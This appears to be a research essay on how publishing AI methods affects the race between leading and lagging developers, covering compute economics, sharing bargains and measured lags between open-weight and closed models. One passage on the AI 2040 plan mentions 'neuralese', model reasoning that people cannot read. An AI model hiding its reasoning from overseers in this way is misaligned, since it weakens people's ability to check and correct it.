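When published methods make training more efficient, total spending may rise, and the increase could come from leaders, laggards or both. Suppose a model's revenue grows with the square root of its effective compute. The most profitable training budget is then proportional to the efficiency of the developer's methods, so a method that triples efficiency also triples the budget. A leader that used to spend $1 billion now spends $3 billion, and a laggard that used to spend $100 million now spends $300 million. Effective compute grows ninefold for both, and the leader still has ten times as much as the laggard.

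If the laggard can't spend more on compute, because investors refuse or export controls keep it from buying chips, its effective compute only triples. The ratio then rises from 10 to 30, even though the method works equally well for both developers. If chip production is slow to expand, the leader's extra orders may also raise the price the laggard pays for chips.

The rebound favours the laggard if the leader can't expand but the laggard can. A leader may already be using all the chips and electricity it can get, or its product may be so close to a performance ceiling that a larger model wouldn't earn more. In the example, the laggard would triple its spending while the leader's stayed at $1 billion, and the ratio would fall to 3.3. A published method can also bring in developers who previously had no reason to train a model. If the cost of a useful model falls from $300 million to $100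 million, a company with $100 million may enter the market.

How developers respond depends largely on the kind of method. Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to improve performance even at unprecedented scales, which gives the richest labs a reason to train larger models than they had planned, while it says distillation mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper. Publishing innovations like those in DeepSeek-V3 is therefore more likely to lead the top labs to spend more. The two sides of the dispute over DeepSeek's effect on chip sales were partly describing different uses of the same savings.

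### The reward for making a discovery

Publication also affects companies' incentive to do research. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) sets out an argument that goes back to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Kenneth Arrow. If rivals can use a discovery for free, the discoverer captures only part of its value, so companies have less reason to pay for research.

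For example, a lab is considering a research project that would cost $50 million. The method would save the lab $30 million on running its own models and, if rivals didn't have the method, would bring in another $60 million from customers who switched. The project would earn the lab $40 million if it could keep the method secret, but lose $20 million if it had to publish.

A lab with ten times as many users might save $300 million on running costs with the same method, so it would make $250 million from the project even if every rival got it on the same day. A rule forcing everyone to publish would therefore stop the smaller lab's research first, although the smaller lab could read the larger one's results.

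The larger lab profits because it owns what economists call a complementary asset, something that makes the method more valuable and that a reader can't copy. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a way to reach difficult ore and gains from the ore in its own mines even if other companies copy the technique. David Teece argued in 1986 that when a product is easy to imitate, the profits often go to the owners of such assets rather than the inventor. One of his examples was EMI, the British company that introduced the CT scanner and then lost the market to competitors such as General Electric.

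In AI, the complementary assets are compute, data and distribution (an established way of reaching customers). When methods become public, these assets account for more of the difference between developers. This supports the view that compute decides who gains, but the company that owns the assets needn't be the one that leads in methods. Google had plenty of all three when it published the Transformer, yet OpenAI overtook it using Microsoft's chips. A developer with good ideas and willing investors can rent chips, but it can't acquire a billion users as easily.

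Bostrom gives reasons why commercial research could continue under openness. Copying takes time, so an inventor usually has a head start. Companies also do original research so that their staff can understand and use other people's research, and they let researchers publish because good researchers want a reputation. Allowing publication could matter most to labs that can't match the leaders' salaries.

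He also distinguishes a rule that makes everyone publish from one developer's decision to do so. The rule reduces every company's expected reward for research, and he can't tell whether it would speed up or slow down progress. A single developer's decision is more likely to speed up progress because rivals can still keep their own secrets. But he also cites a model by Saint-Paul in which free research can displace so much commercial research that growth falls.

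### Publishing algorithms to discourage the search for them

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the non-profit AI Futures Project, treats the loss of incentive as an advantage. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls its plan "Plan A" because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on the proposal in July.

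The *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency". Leading developers would make nearly all their algorithms, code and documentation public immediately, but would keep model weights and much of their training data secure. Outsiders could pay to run experiments in the same data centres as the companies' own researchers.

The supplement argues that AI companies' main protection against competitors is their lead in algorithms, which gives them a strong incentive to race for better ones. If they had to share every algorithm, they would lose both the protection and the incentive. One example is "neuralese", a possible way for models to reason in a form that people can't read. Many researchers would prefer to avoid it because readable reasoning helps them check what a model is doing. Today a company might develop it anyway, for fear that a rival will. Under the proposal,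 the company would see any serious attempt by a rival, and its own attempt would make its models harder to monitor without giving it a lasting advantage.

The proposal predicts that publication will help other companies catch up, including those in other countries, and describes this as a safeguard against too much power in a few hands. It also predicts that leading companies will object.

The argument assumes that algorithms are the leaders' main advantage. If compute is a larger advantage, as much of the evidence on frontier models suggests, companies that could no longer compete on algorithms would compete harder for chips. Plan A deals with this by having governments agree to monitor and limit AI development. Without such an agreement, a lab that published its methods today would leave its rivals free to use the savings for larger training runs.

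Sharing everything could also speed up progress even if each company spent less on research, because nobody would have to rediscover methods that others had already found. Plan A combines incentives with direct government limits on the pace of algorithmic progress.

Companies might respond by moving their research to areas they could still keep private. The supplement estimates, very roughly, that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under total transparency. It counts dataset improvements as part of that progress, and large datasets are harder to pass on than a new architecture. A company that had to publish its architectures could put its money into data instead, which would favour developers who can afford a lot of it.

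The same estimates suggest that secrecy protects less than companies may hope. About 47 percent would leak if researchers worked inside a secure site but could come and go, and 14 percent would leak even if they couldn't leave. Full publication would add only 20 percentage points to the 47 percent. The project's members say they aren't security experts and would like others to make their own forecasts.

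### Does openness make the race closer?

Plan A expects openness to reduce racing, but Bostrom expects the opposite. He argues that openness about science and code would make the final stages of a race to superintelligence closer, because developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in compute and data. A leader that needed six months to make its system safe might lose the lead by pausing. It might also feel unable to use a safety measure that slowed its system. The two arguments are compatible if governments can enforce limits on development, since companies would then have less opportunity to race, but Bostrom's argument better fits present conditions.

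His argument applies mainly to developers with similar amounts of compute. Suppose two leading labs have equal compute, but one has private methods worth a factor of three. If methods improve efficiency tenfold a year, that lab is about six months ahead, and publishing its methods would eliminate the lead. A third developer, with a tenth of the compute, would go from about 18 months behind the first lab to 12. The first lab could still pause for six months and stay ahead of the third developer, but the second lab would now pull ahead during the pause.

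Bostrom thinks openness could either help or hurt existing powers. Buying compute is easier than making a breakthrough, so if compute is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms gives more influence to those who already have money. But openness removes one advantage of size, because a small group no longer has to make every discovery itself.

In a simple model, a large group and a small one race to build a system that requires three new ideas. Both make discoveries at random, but the large group makes them ten times as fast. If neither shares anything, the small group finds all three ideas first in about one race in 150. If both publish each idea as soon as they find it, whoever finds the third idea wins, and the small group does so in one race in 11. Sharing increases its chances about fourteenfold, though it still usually loses.

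This result assumes that whoever finds the final idea already has enough computing power to win with it. In current AI development, the finder would probably still need a large training run to exploit the idea, and a leader that read about it could start its own run soon afterwards. The example fits small research groups competing for a discovery better than it fits companies competing to sell the best model.

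### Sharing to keep a rival out of the race

A leader may also share discoveries in return for a rival's promise not to compete. Stafford and Trager model such a bargain between two states in a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution* (2022). In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The first to make enough discoveries reaches transformative AI and gains a lasting advantage, while the other suffers a lasting loss. Neither knows in advance how many discoveries are needed.

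Under the bargain, the laggard does no research of its own. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, both return to racing permanently. As long as both keep to it, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying to develop it. Both also face fewer accidents, because only the leader is testing new technology.

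Whether the bargain holds depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a bargain. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. If the benefits are moderate and the stakes of winning are high, the bargain holds only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which they call the "Goldilocks" effect. A close laggard prefers to race because it might win, and a leader that is far ahead stops sharing because it has too little to fear from the laggard.

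In one of the paper's numerical examples, both sides accept the bargain only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard refuses if it is one discovery behind, and the leader refuses if the gap is three or more. When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 per period, the leader refuses at every gap because a race is no longer dangerous enough to be worth preventing. A higher penalty for losing can therefore make sharing more likely.

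Sharing technology with a laggard sometimes works where only paying it to stay out fails. If the laggard does no research and receives no technology, it falls further behind each year until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Some of those states were close enough to building a bomb to have bargaining power. Historians disagree about how far the United States intended the treaty as a trade, but many of the states without weapons insisted on something in return.

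The bargain works because the leader can stop sending technology to a state that cheats. With ordinary publication, a leader can't stop one developer from reading a paper or make readers promise not to compete. The model also has only two players and leaves out compute. A laggard with a tenth of the leader's compute might be too weak a threat for the leader to offer it a deal, however much it knew. The delay is the part of the model that most resembles publication, because a leader that publishes only methods it has already improved on can give laggards something useful and stay ahead.

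Such bargains also depend on what rivals can see. Stafford and Trager find that theirs can sometimes survive even when one side can't check whether the other is complying. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a more recent paper, *Racing to Ruin*, in which better monitoring can make stopping more or less stable. If two firms trust each other moderately, faster news of a rival's decision to stop can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Once the news travels fast enough, stopping becomes stable again. That paper concerns monitoring whether rivals have stopped, not sharing methods, but Plan A would make both kinds of information public.

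### When sharing leaves the odds unchanged

Michael Strevens's *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017) asks why scientists share results with competitors when only the first to make a discovery gets the credit. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the scientific norm of sharing findings.) As *Openness norms in AGI development* explains, Strevens considers a group's "race-clinching probability", the chance that it finishes ahead of a competing group, given that both would eventually have succeeded. Under several assumptions about its effects, sharing does not change this probability.

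To see why, suppose a leader and a laggard are trying to make the same discovery, and each has a constant chance of success per month. The leader works twice as fast, so it finishes first two-thirds of the time. The table shows how sharing changes their speeds, with the laggard's original speed set at 1.

| Effect of sharing | Leader's speed | Laggard's speed | Leader finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
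| No sharing | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Both twice as fast | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Leader twice as fast, laggard four times | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Leader three times as fast, laggard twice | 6 | 2 | 75% |

In the second row, everyone benefits from an earlier discovery, and neither group loses its place. Strevens also gets this result if sharing brings both groups forward by the same amount of time. The result fails in the last two rows because sharing helps one group more than the other. Both situations are realistic in AI. A laggard may learn far more from a leader's papers than the leader learns from the laggard's (third row), or the leader may have the compute to use shared methods better (fourth row).

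The result is also limited because the race-clinching probability covers only cases in which both groups would eventually have succeeded. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of making the discovery and the laggard 20 percent, and that the leader gets there first in 70 percent of the cases in which both would succeed. If sharing raises their chances of success to 90 and 60 percent, the leader still wins 70 percent of those cases. But its overall chance of being first falls slightly, from 75 to 74 percent, while the laggard's rises from 9 to 22 percent. Most of the laggard's gain comes from cases in which nobody would otherwise have made the discovery.

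*Openness norms in AGI development* doubts that AI developers would agree to share everything, because they can often guess who would gain more from sharing. Strevens's argument for such an agreement would be more persuasive if no developer knew whether it was ahead. The post suggests that developers agree to share only safety research, which is less likely to change who wins.

*Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) explains why scientists might share their results without any agreement to do so. In its model, scientists compete to finish a project with several stages, and whoever publishes a stage first gets the credit for it. A scientist who waits to publish has a better chance of finishing the next stage first, but risks losing credit for the current one. If early stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as later ones, scientists do best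 by publishing each stage as they finish it.

That condition probably fails for a company trying to build the most capable AI, since it makes most of its money at the end, when it has a product to sell. It is more likely to hold for academics, who can build a career on intermediate results. So the model can explain why universities keep publishing methods after leading labs have stopped.

### Who chooses to open up

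Some companies publish too, and a recent paper helps to explain which. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) analyzes the decision to release a model, not a method, but much of the reasoning applies to both. A developer that opens its work gains from outsiders' improvements and a better reputation, while its rivals gain from using the work. The paper assumes that each developer cares only about its position relative to its best competitor. If everyone else stays closed, a developer should open its work when doing so improves its own position more than the best competitor's.

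Three hypothetical developers have capability scores of 100, 90 and 50, and each would gain 5 points from outsiders by opening its work. If the weakest opens its work and its rivals gain 2 points each, it rises to 55 and the leader rises to 102, so the gap between them narrows from 50 points to 47. If the strongest opens its work and the second developer gains 8 points, they rise to 105 and 98, so the strongest developer's lead shrinks from 10 points to 7. The weakest therefore opens its work and the strongest stays closed, even though both would get the same help from outsiders.

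The model fits the contrast between DeepSeek's openness and OpenAI's secrecy, but it assumes that leaders learn little from developers who are far behind. If the weakest developer's work were worth 8 points to the strongest instead of 2, publishing it would leave the weakest further behind. So a lab with little compute and an unusually good method may have as much reason to keep it secret as a leader does, unless it needs outside researchers, investors or recruits badly enough to accept the loss.

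## Have lagging developers caught up, and was publication the cause?

Lagging developers have come close to the leaders but haven't caught them. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three to ten months, depending on the test and how researchers measured the gap. Most of the strongest open-weight developers are now Chinese, so Chinese labs trail American ones by a similar margin.

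### Counting the months

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that has led the index since 2023 was American.

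The average lag is longer for Chinese models partly because Meta made the best open-weight models early in the period. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that counting only Chinese open models hardly changes the lag after July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but makes it notably longer before then. Chinese labs gained more ground than the average for open-weight models suggests, because they replaced Meta, an American company with plenty of compute, as the makers of the best open-weight models.

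To calculate the four-month lag, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day of the period and finds the last date on which the world's best model wasn't significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

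That is a lenient standard. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2, slightly below GPT-5's score from the previous August. The two models' uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so Kimi K2.5 probably counts as having caught up despite its lower best estimate. If Epoch AI required a higher best estimate, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open models averaged 8 points below the leaders in early 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, so six or seven months is a better estimate of the lag than four.

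Models come out at intervals, so a laggard rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that researchers can compare the laggard with the next leading model above it, which makes the lag look too short, or with the one below, which makes it look too long. They can also fit smooth curves to both groups. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) uses the next model above. On that basis, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it scored 51 on a different index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached in March. The best closed model by June scored 60.

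All of these figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the laggard's present level. The laggard may need longer than that to reach the leaders' present level.

### Harder tests for laggards

A developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by training on similar questions, or on the questions themselves if it doesn't filter them out of its data. *How far behind are open models?* tests for this by separating nine public benchmarks from eight whose questions are mostly private. For each benchmark, it sets thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later.

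The open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones, most likely because their developers tune more heavily for public tests. Other factors could also make the private gap look longer than it is. Some testers run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and the models may perform slightly worse there. OpenAI has had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the "private" benchmarks, which could have helped closed models cross its thresholds sooner. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 judge which comparisons were fair and then overruled it in several cases, so another team might have got somewhat different numbers.

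The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put the lag at the longer end, estimating that DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual test with photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

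In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some solvable without security training and others requiring an expert. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The lag had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured for most of 2025.

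The narrowing may not last. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. In October, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on its index of hacking ability. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their figures don't show whether the gap grew over the summer.

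Release dates also make the gap between leading and lagging developers look smaller than it is. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *GLM-5.3*, from his newsletter Interconnects, that Zhipu AI probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If a leader tests a finished model for three months and a laggard takes a week, a four-month gap between their releases means that the laggard finished its model nearly seven months after the leader. Lambert thinks this difference in release speed is probably the biggest reason Chinese labs seem to stay so close.

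### The gap in compute

Open-weight models have improved a great deal without much growth in their training runs. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some leading models.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
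| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Open | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. But xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower, so the ratio depends heavily on which leader we choose. Kimi K2.5 also used less than a sixth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The newest open models are larger, and Epoch AI doesn't give compute figures for the closed models from 2026 in its list, so the current ratio is uncertain.

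Epoch AI reports that the training compute gap between Chinese and American models has grown, though not dramatically. It guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute budgets hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. It expects Chinese labs to have trouble narrowing the gap over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls and weak domestic chip production hold China back.

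Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI describes as Zhipu AI's chief executive, has said that the capability gap between the United States and China may be widening. His view deserves some weight because his company would benefit if people believed the opposite. But it was a brief remark, made before his company released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The private benchmarks support him, since the gap on them was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI's hacking tests do not support him, at least up to June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations gives a reason to expect the gap to widen: American companies use their best models to speed up the development of the next ones.

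### What it costs to match an older model

A laggard with a constant budget can still reach the leaders' old level if the compute needed for that level falls quickly enough. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast it falls using the statistical method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, so that b stayed constant. The average was 0.168. They then worked out b for the best models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

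The uncertainty range is 1 to 50, mostly because k is hard to estimate. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and an annual gain of 4x, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20x. A lower k means that added compute improves capability less, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They also assume that methods help equally at every compute budget, which may not be true.

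The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got its much higher figures by sorting models by capability level and tracking the least compute any model had used to reach each level. The median level gives the 16-fold annual fall, and a weighted average gives the 60-fold fall.

Some of the difference comes from measuring two kinds of progress. Ho and colleagues' 6x describes improvements among models that were the world's best at release. The developer of such a model wants to reach a new level first, even if that is expensive. A follower already knows that the level is attainable, can learn from everything that has come out since, and can train on the output of better models. It can then look for the cheapest way to get there. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, their estimate rose from 6x to 9x.

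DeepSeek-V3.2 came out about nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and outscored it with an eighth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given score falls about 15-fold a year. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 may have benefited from distillation, and its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train any teacher model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason.

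The main objection to MIRI's figures is that some of the first models to reach a level were unusually wasteful. A critic argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had driven the result, because both relied on huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Recalculating without them lowered the average from about 60x to 44x but left the median at 16x, and the critic withdrew that part of the objection. Other problems remain:

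- The estimates for individual capability levels range from almost no progress to a factor of more than 19,000 a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable.
- Later models may have had more training aimed at benchmarks, so they may not really match the earlier models that they appear to equal.
- Reasoning models use more compute when they answer, and a count of training compute misses this cost.

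These are good reasons to prefer the median, and to treat even the median as a little high for real work. But the critic who gave them expected a roughly 13-fold fall on one index over the following year, so the two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggested.

We can check these rates against the measured lags. A developer that always had a tenth of the leader's compute would be 15 months behind if the compute requirement fell sixfold a year, 10 months behind at 16-fold, and about 7 months behind at 60-fold. The lags on private benchmarks and in most government tests are between seven and ten months, so they fit the higher rates better. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lags and the rates come from many of the same models and benchmarks. It also doesn't show whether published methods caused the requirement to fall, since distillation and better data lower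 it too.

### When the leaders stopped publishing

If lagging developers had depended on the leaders' latest papers, they should have fallen further behind after 2023, when the leading labs became much more secretive. For example, if secret methods had tripled the leaders' advantage every year, that advantage would have grown by an extra factor of 27 in three years. At tenfold annual growth, this would have added about 17 months to the lag.

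The lag did not change by that much. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. On private benchmarks, the lag shrank until January 2025 and then grew, while on AISI's hacking tests it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026.

The two best-known cases of catching up also don't follow the pattern. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was the one that did. Yet DeepSeek released the first really capable open reasoning model only four months after o1-preview. OpenAI had kept the recipes for both GPT-4 and o1-preview secret, so secrecy can't explain why one took so much longer to match than the other. Cost probably explains the difference, because matching GPT-4 took a new training run on the scale of GPT-4's own, whereas DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model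 it had already trained.

The index scores can also be used to estimate roughly how much the leaders gain from their secret methods. Judging by the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 23 index points, so ten times as much compute adds about 9 points. A lag of eight to ten months on private benchmarks is then a gap of 9 to 12 points, equivalent to 11 to 20 times as much effective compute. GPT-5 had about 11 times the raw compute of Kimi K2.5, so by this estimate better methods at most doubled the leaders' compute advantage. With the lower value of k from Llama 3.1, better methods could have multiplied it by three to six, which is still far below 27.

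However, this test can't rule out that the laggards would have come closer if the leaders had kept publishing their methods. No one has measured how much each lab disclosed each year, so we can't compare the lag with disclosure directly. Laggards could also keep using methods that Google and OpenAI had published earlier, so any effect of secrecy would appear only gradually. And DeepSeek started publishing in detail as OpenAI and Google became more secretive, so publication as a whole didn't stop in 2023.

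### Explanations that fit a steady lag

A lag that stays at several months is compatible with several causes. Each predicts something else that we can look for.

| Possible main cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Papers from other labs and universities | Labs adopt a method soon after its paper appears, and laggards stay close to one another |
| Distillation | Laggards approach the leaders without passing them, and fall back when they lose access |
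| Released weights | The best lagging models start from another company's weights |
| Hiring | A lab moves ahead after recruiting researchers from a leader |
| Rediscovery | Several labs reproduce an unpublished advance at about the same time |
| Larger budgets | The lag follows the ratio of compute |

Larger training runs explain little of the open-weight developers' progress. From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2.5, training compute rose by a factor of 1.8 while the index score rose 15 points. At 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute accounts for only about 2 of those points. Better methods and data, including reasoning training and anything the developers learned from other models, must explain most of the rest. However, this counts only the models' training runs, and a lab can spend more on experiments and data without enlarging its final run.

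Zhipu AI's latest model, GLM-5.3, has the same base model as GLM-5.2 but was trained with much more reinforcement learning, and the company says that scaling up this later stage was the only change. Lambert also cites rumours that American data companies now sell Chinese labs training environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of checking the results. Chinese labs may be buying many of the same environments that American labs use. A lab can learn how to do reinforcement learning from a paper, but it still has to buy or build the environments.

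Lagging developers clearly benefit from one another's papers. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 uses a modified version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Moonshot also borrowed from DeepSeek for Kimi K2. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 perform about equally well on most public benchmarks, as we would expect if these labs learned from one another. But labs that distilled the same American models could also score similarly, so the scores are weaker evidence than the borrowed designs.

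Chinese labs keep approaching the leaders on Epoch AI's index but never take first place. This pattern fits distillation, but having a tenth of the compute would also produce it. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 does so badly at hacking. Closed models may refuse to write advanced exploits for ordinary customers, which would leave a model trained on their outputs with fewer good examples to learn from. Kimi K3 might instead have had less training on hacking.

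Lambert doubts that distillation is the main cause. He argues that a lab can copy answers but not reinforcement learning environments, the infrastructure to run them at scale, or the algorithms that combine them. His argument is strong for GLM-5.3, if Zhipu AI's description of its training is accurate, but it doesn't rule out distillation earlier, when the model first learned to reason.

The American labs' restrictions on access may provide a better test. If distillation is essential, Chinese models that start training after the restrictions took effect should fall further behind. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026 and scored higher than some of the best American models on a few benchmarks, but the company may have collected data before the restrictions. The next generation's results will be more informative, unless losing access to rented chips sets the same labs back at the same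 time.

Many cheap university projects relied on released weights, but the strongest lagging developers mostly train their own base models. The effect of hiring is harder to assess because nobody outside the labs knows what knowledge new researchers brought with them. Lambert attributes Zhipu AI's supply of skilled people to its close ties with Tsinghua University, one of China's best. Those people may have learned a good deal from published papers as students, so publication can help a lab even when its immediate advantage is its staff.

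Reasoning models are good evidence that labs can rediscover unpublished methods, since several labs built them within months of o1 with little information from OpenAI. But rediscovery is easier for labs that already know more. DeepSeek's engineers worked out R1's recipe although OpenAI hadn't published the final step, but they built on older papers and might not have done it so fast without them.

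A controlled comparison could separate these causes better than measuring the lag can. Researchers could train two models with the same compute and data, one using only methods published before 2023 and the other using everything published since as well, with no outputs from other models in either run. The difference in performance would show how much recent publication helps a lagging developer. Adding data from a leading model to the second run would then show how much distillation contributes. The runs would need to be large enough for reasoning training to work. A Chinese lab could probably run this comparison at a tenth of its usual scale, and fully open projects such as Olmo already document enough of their training for researchers to begin one.
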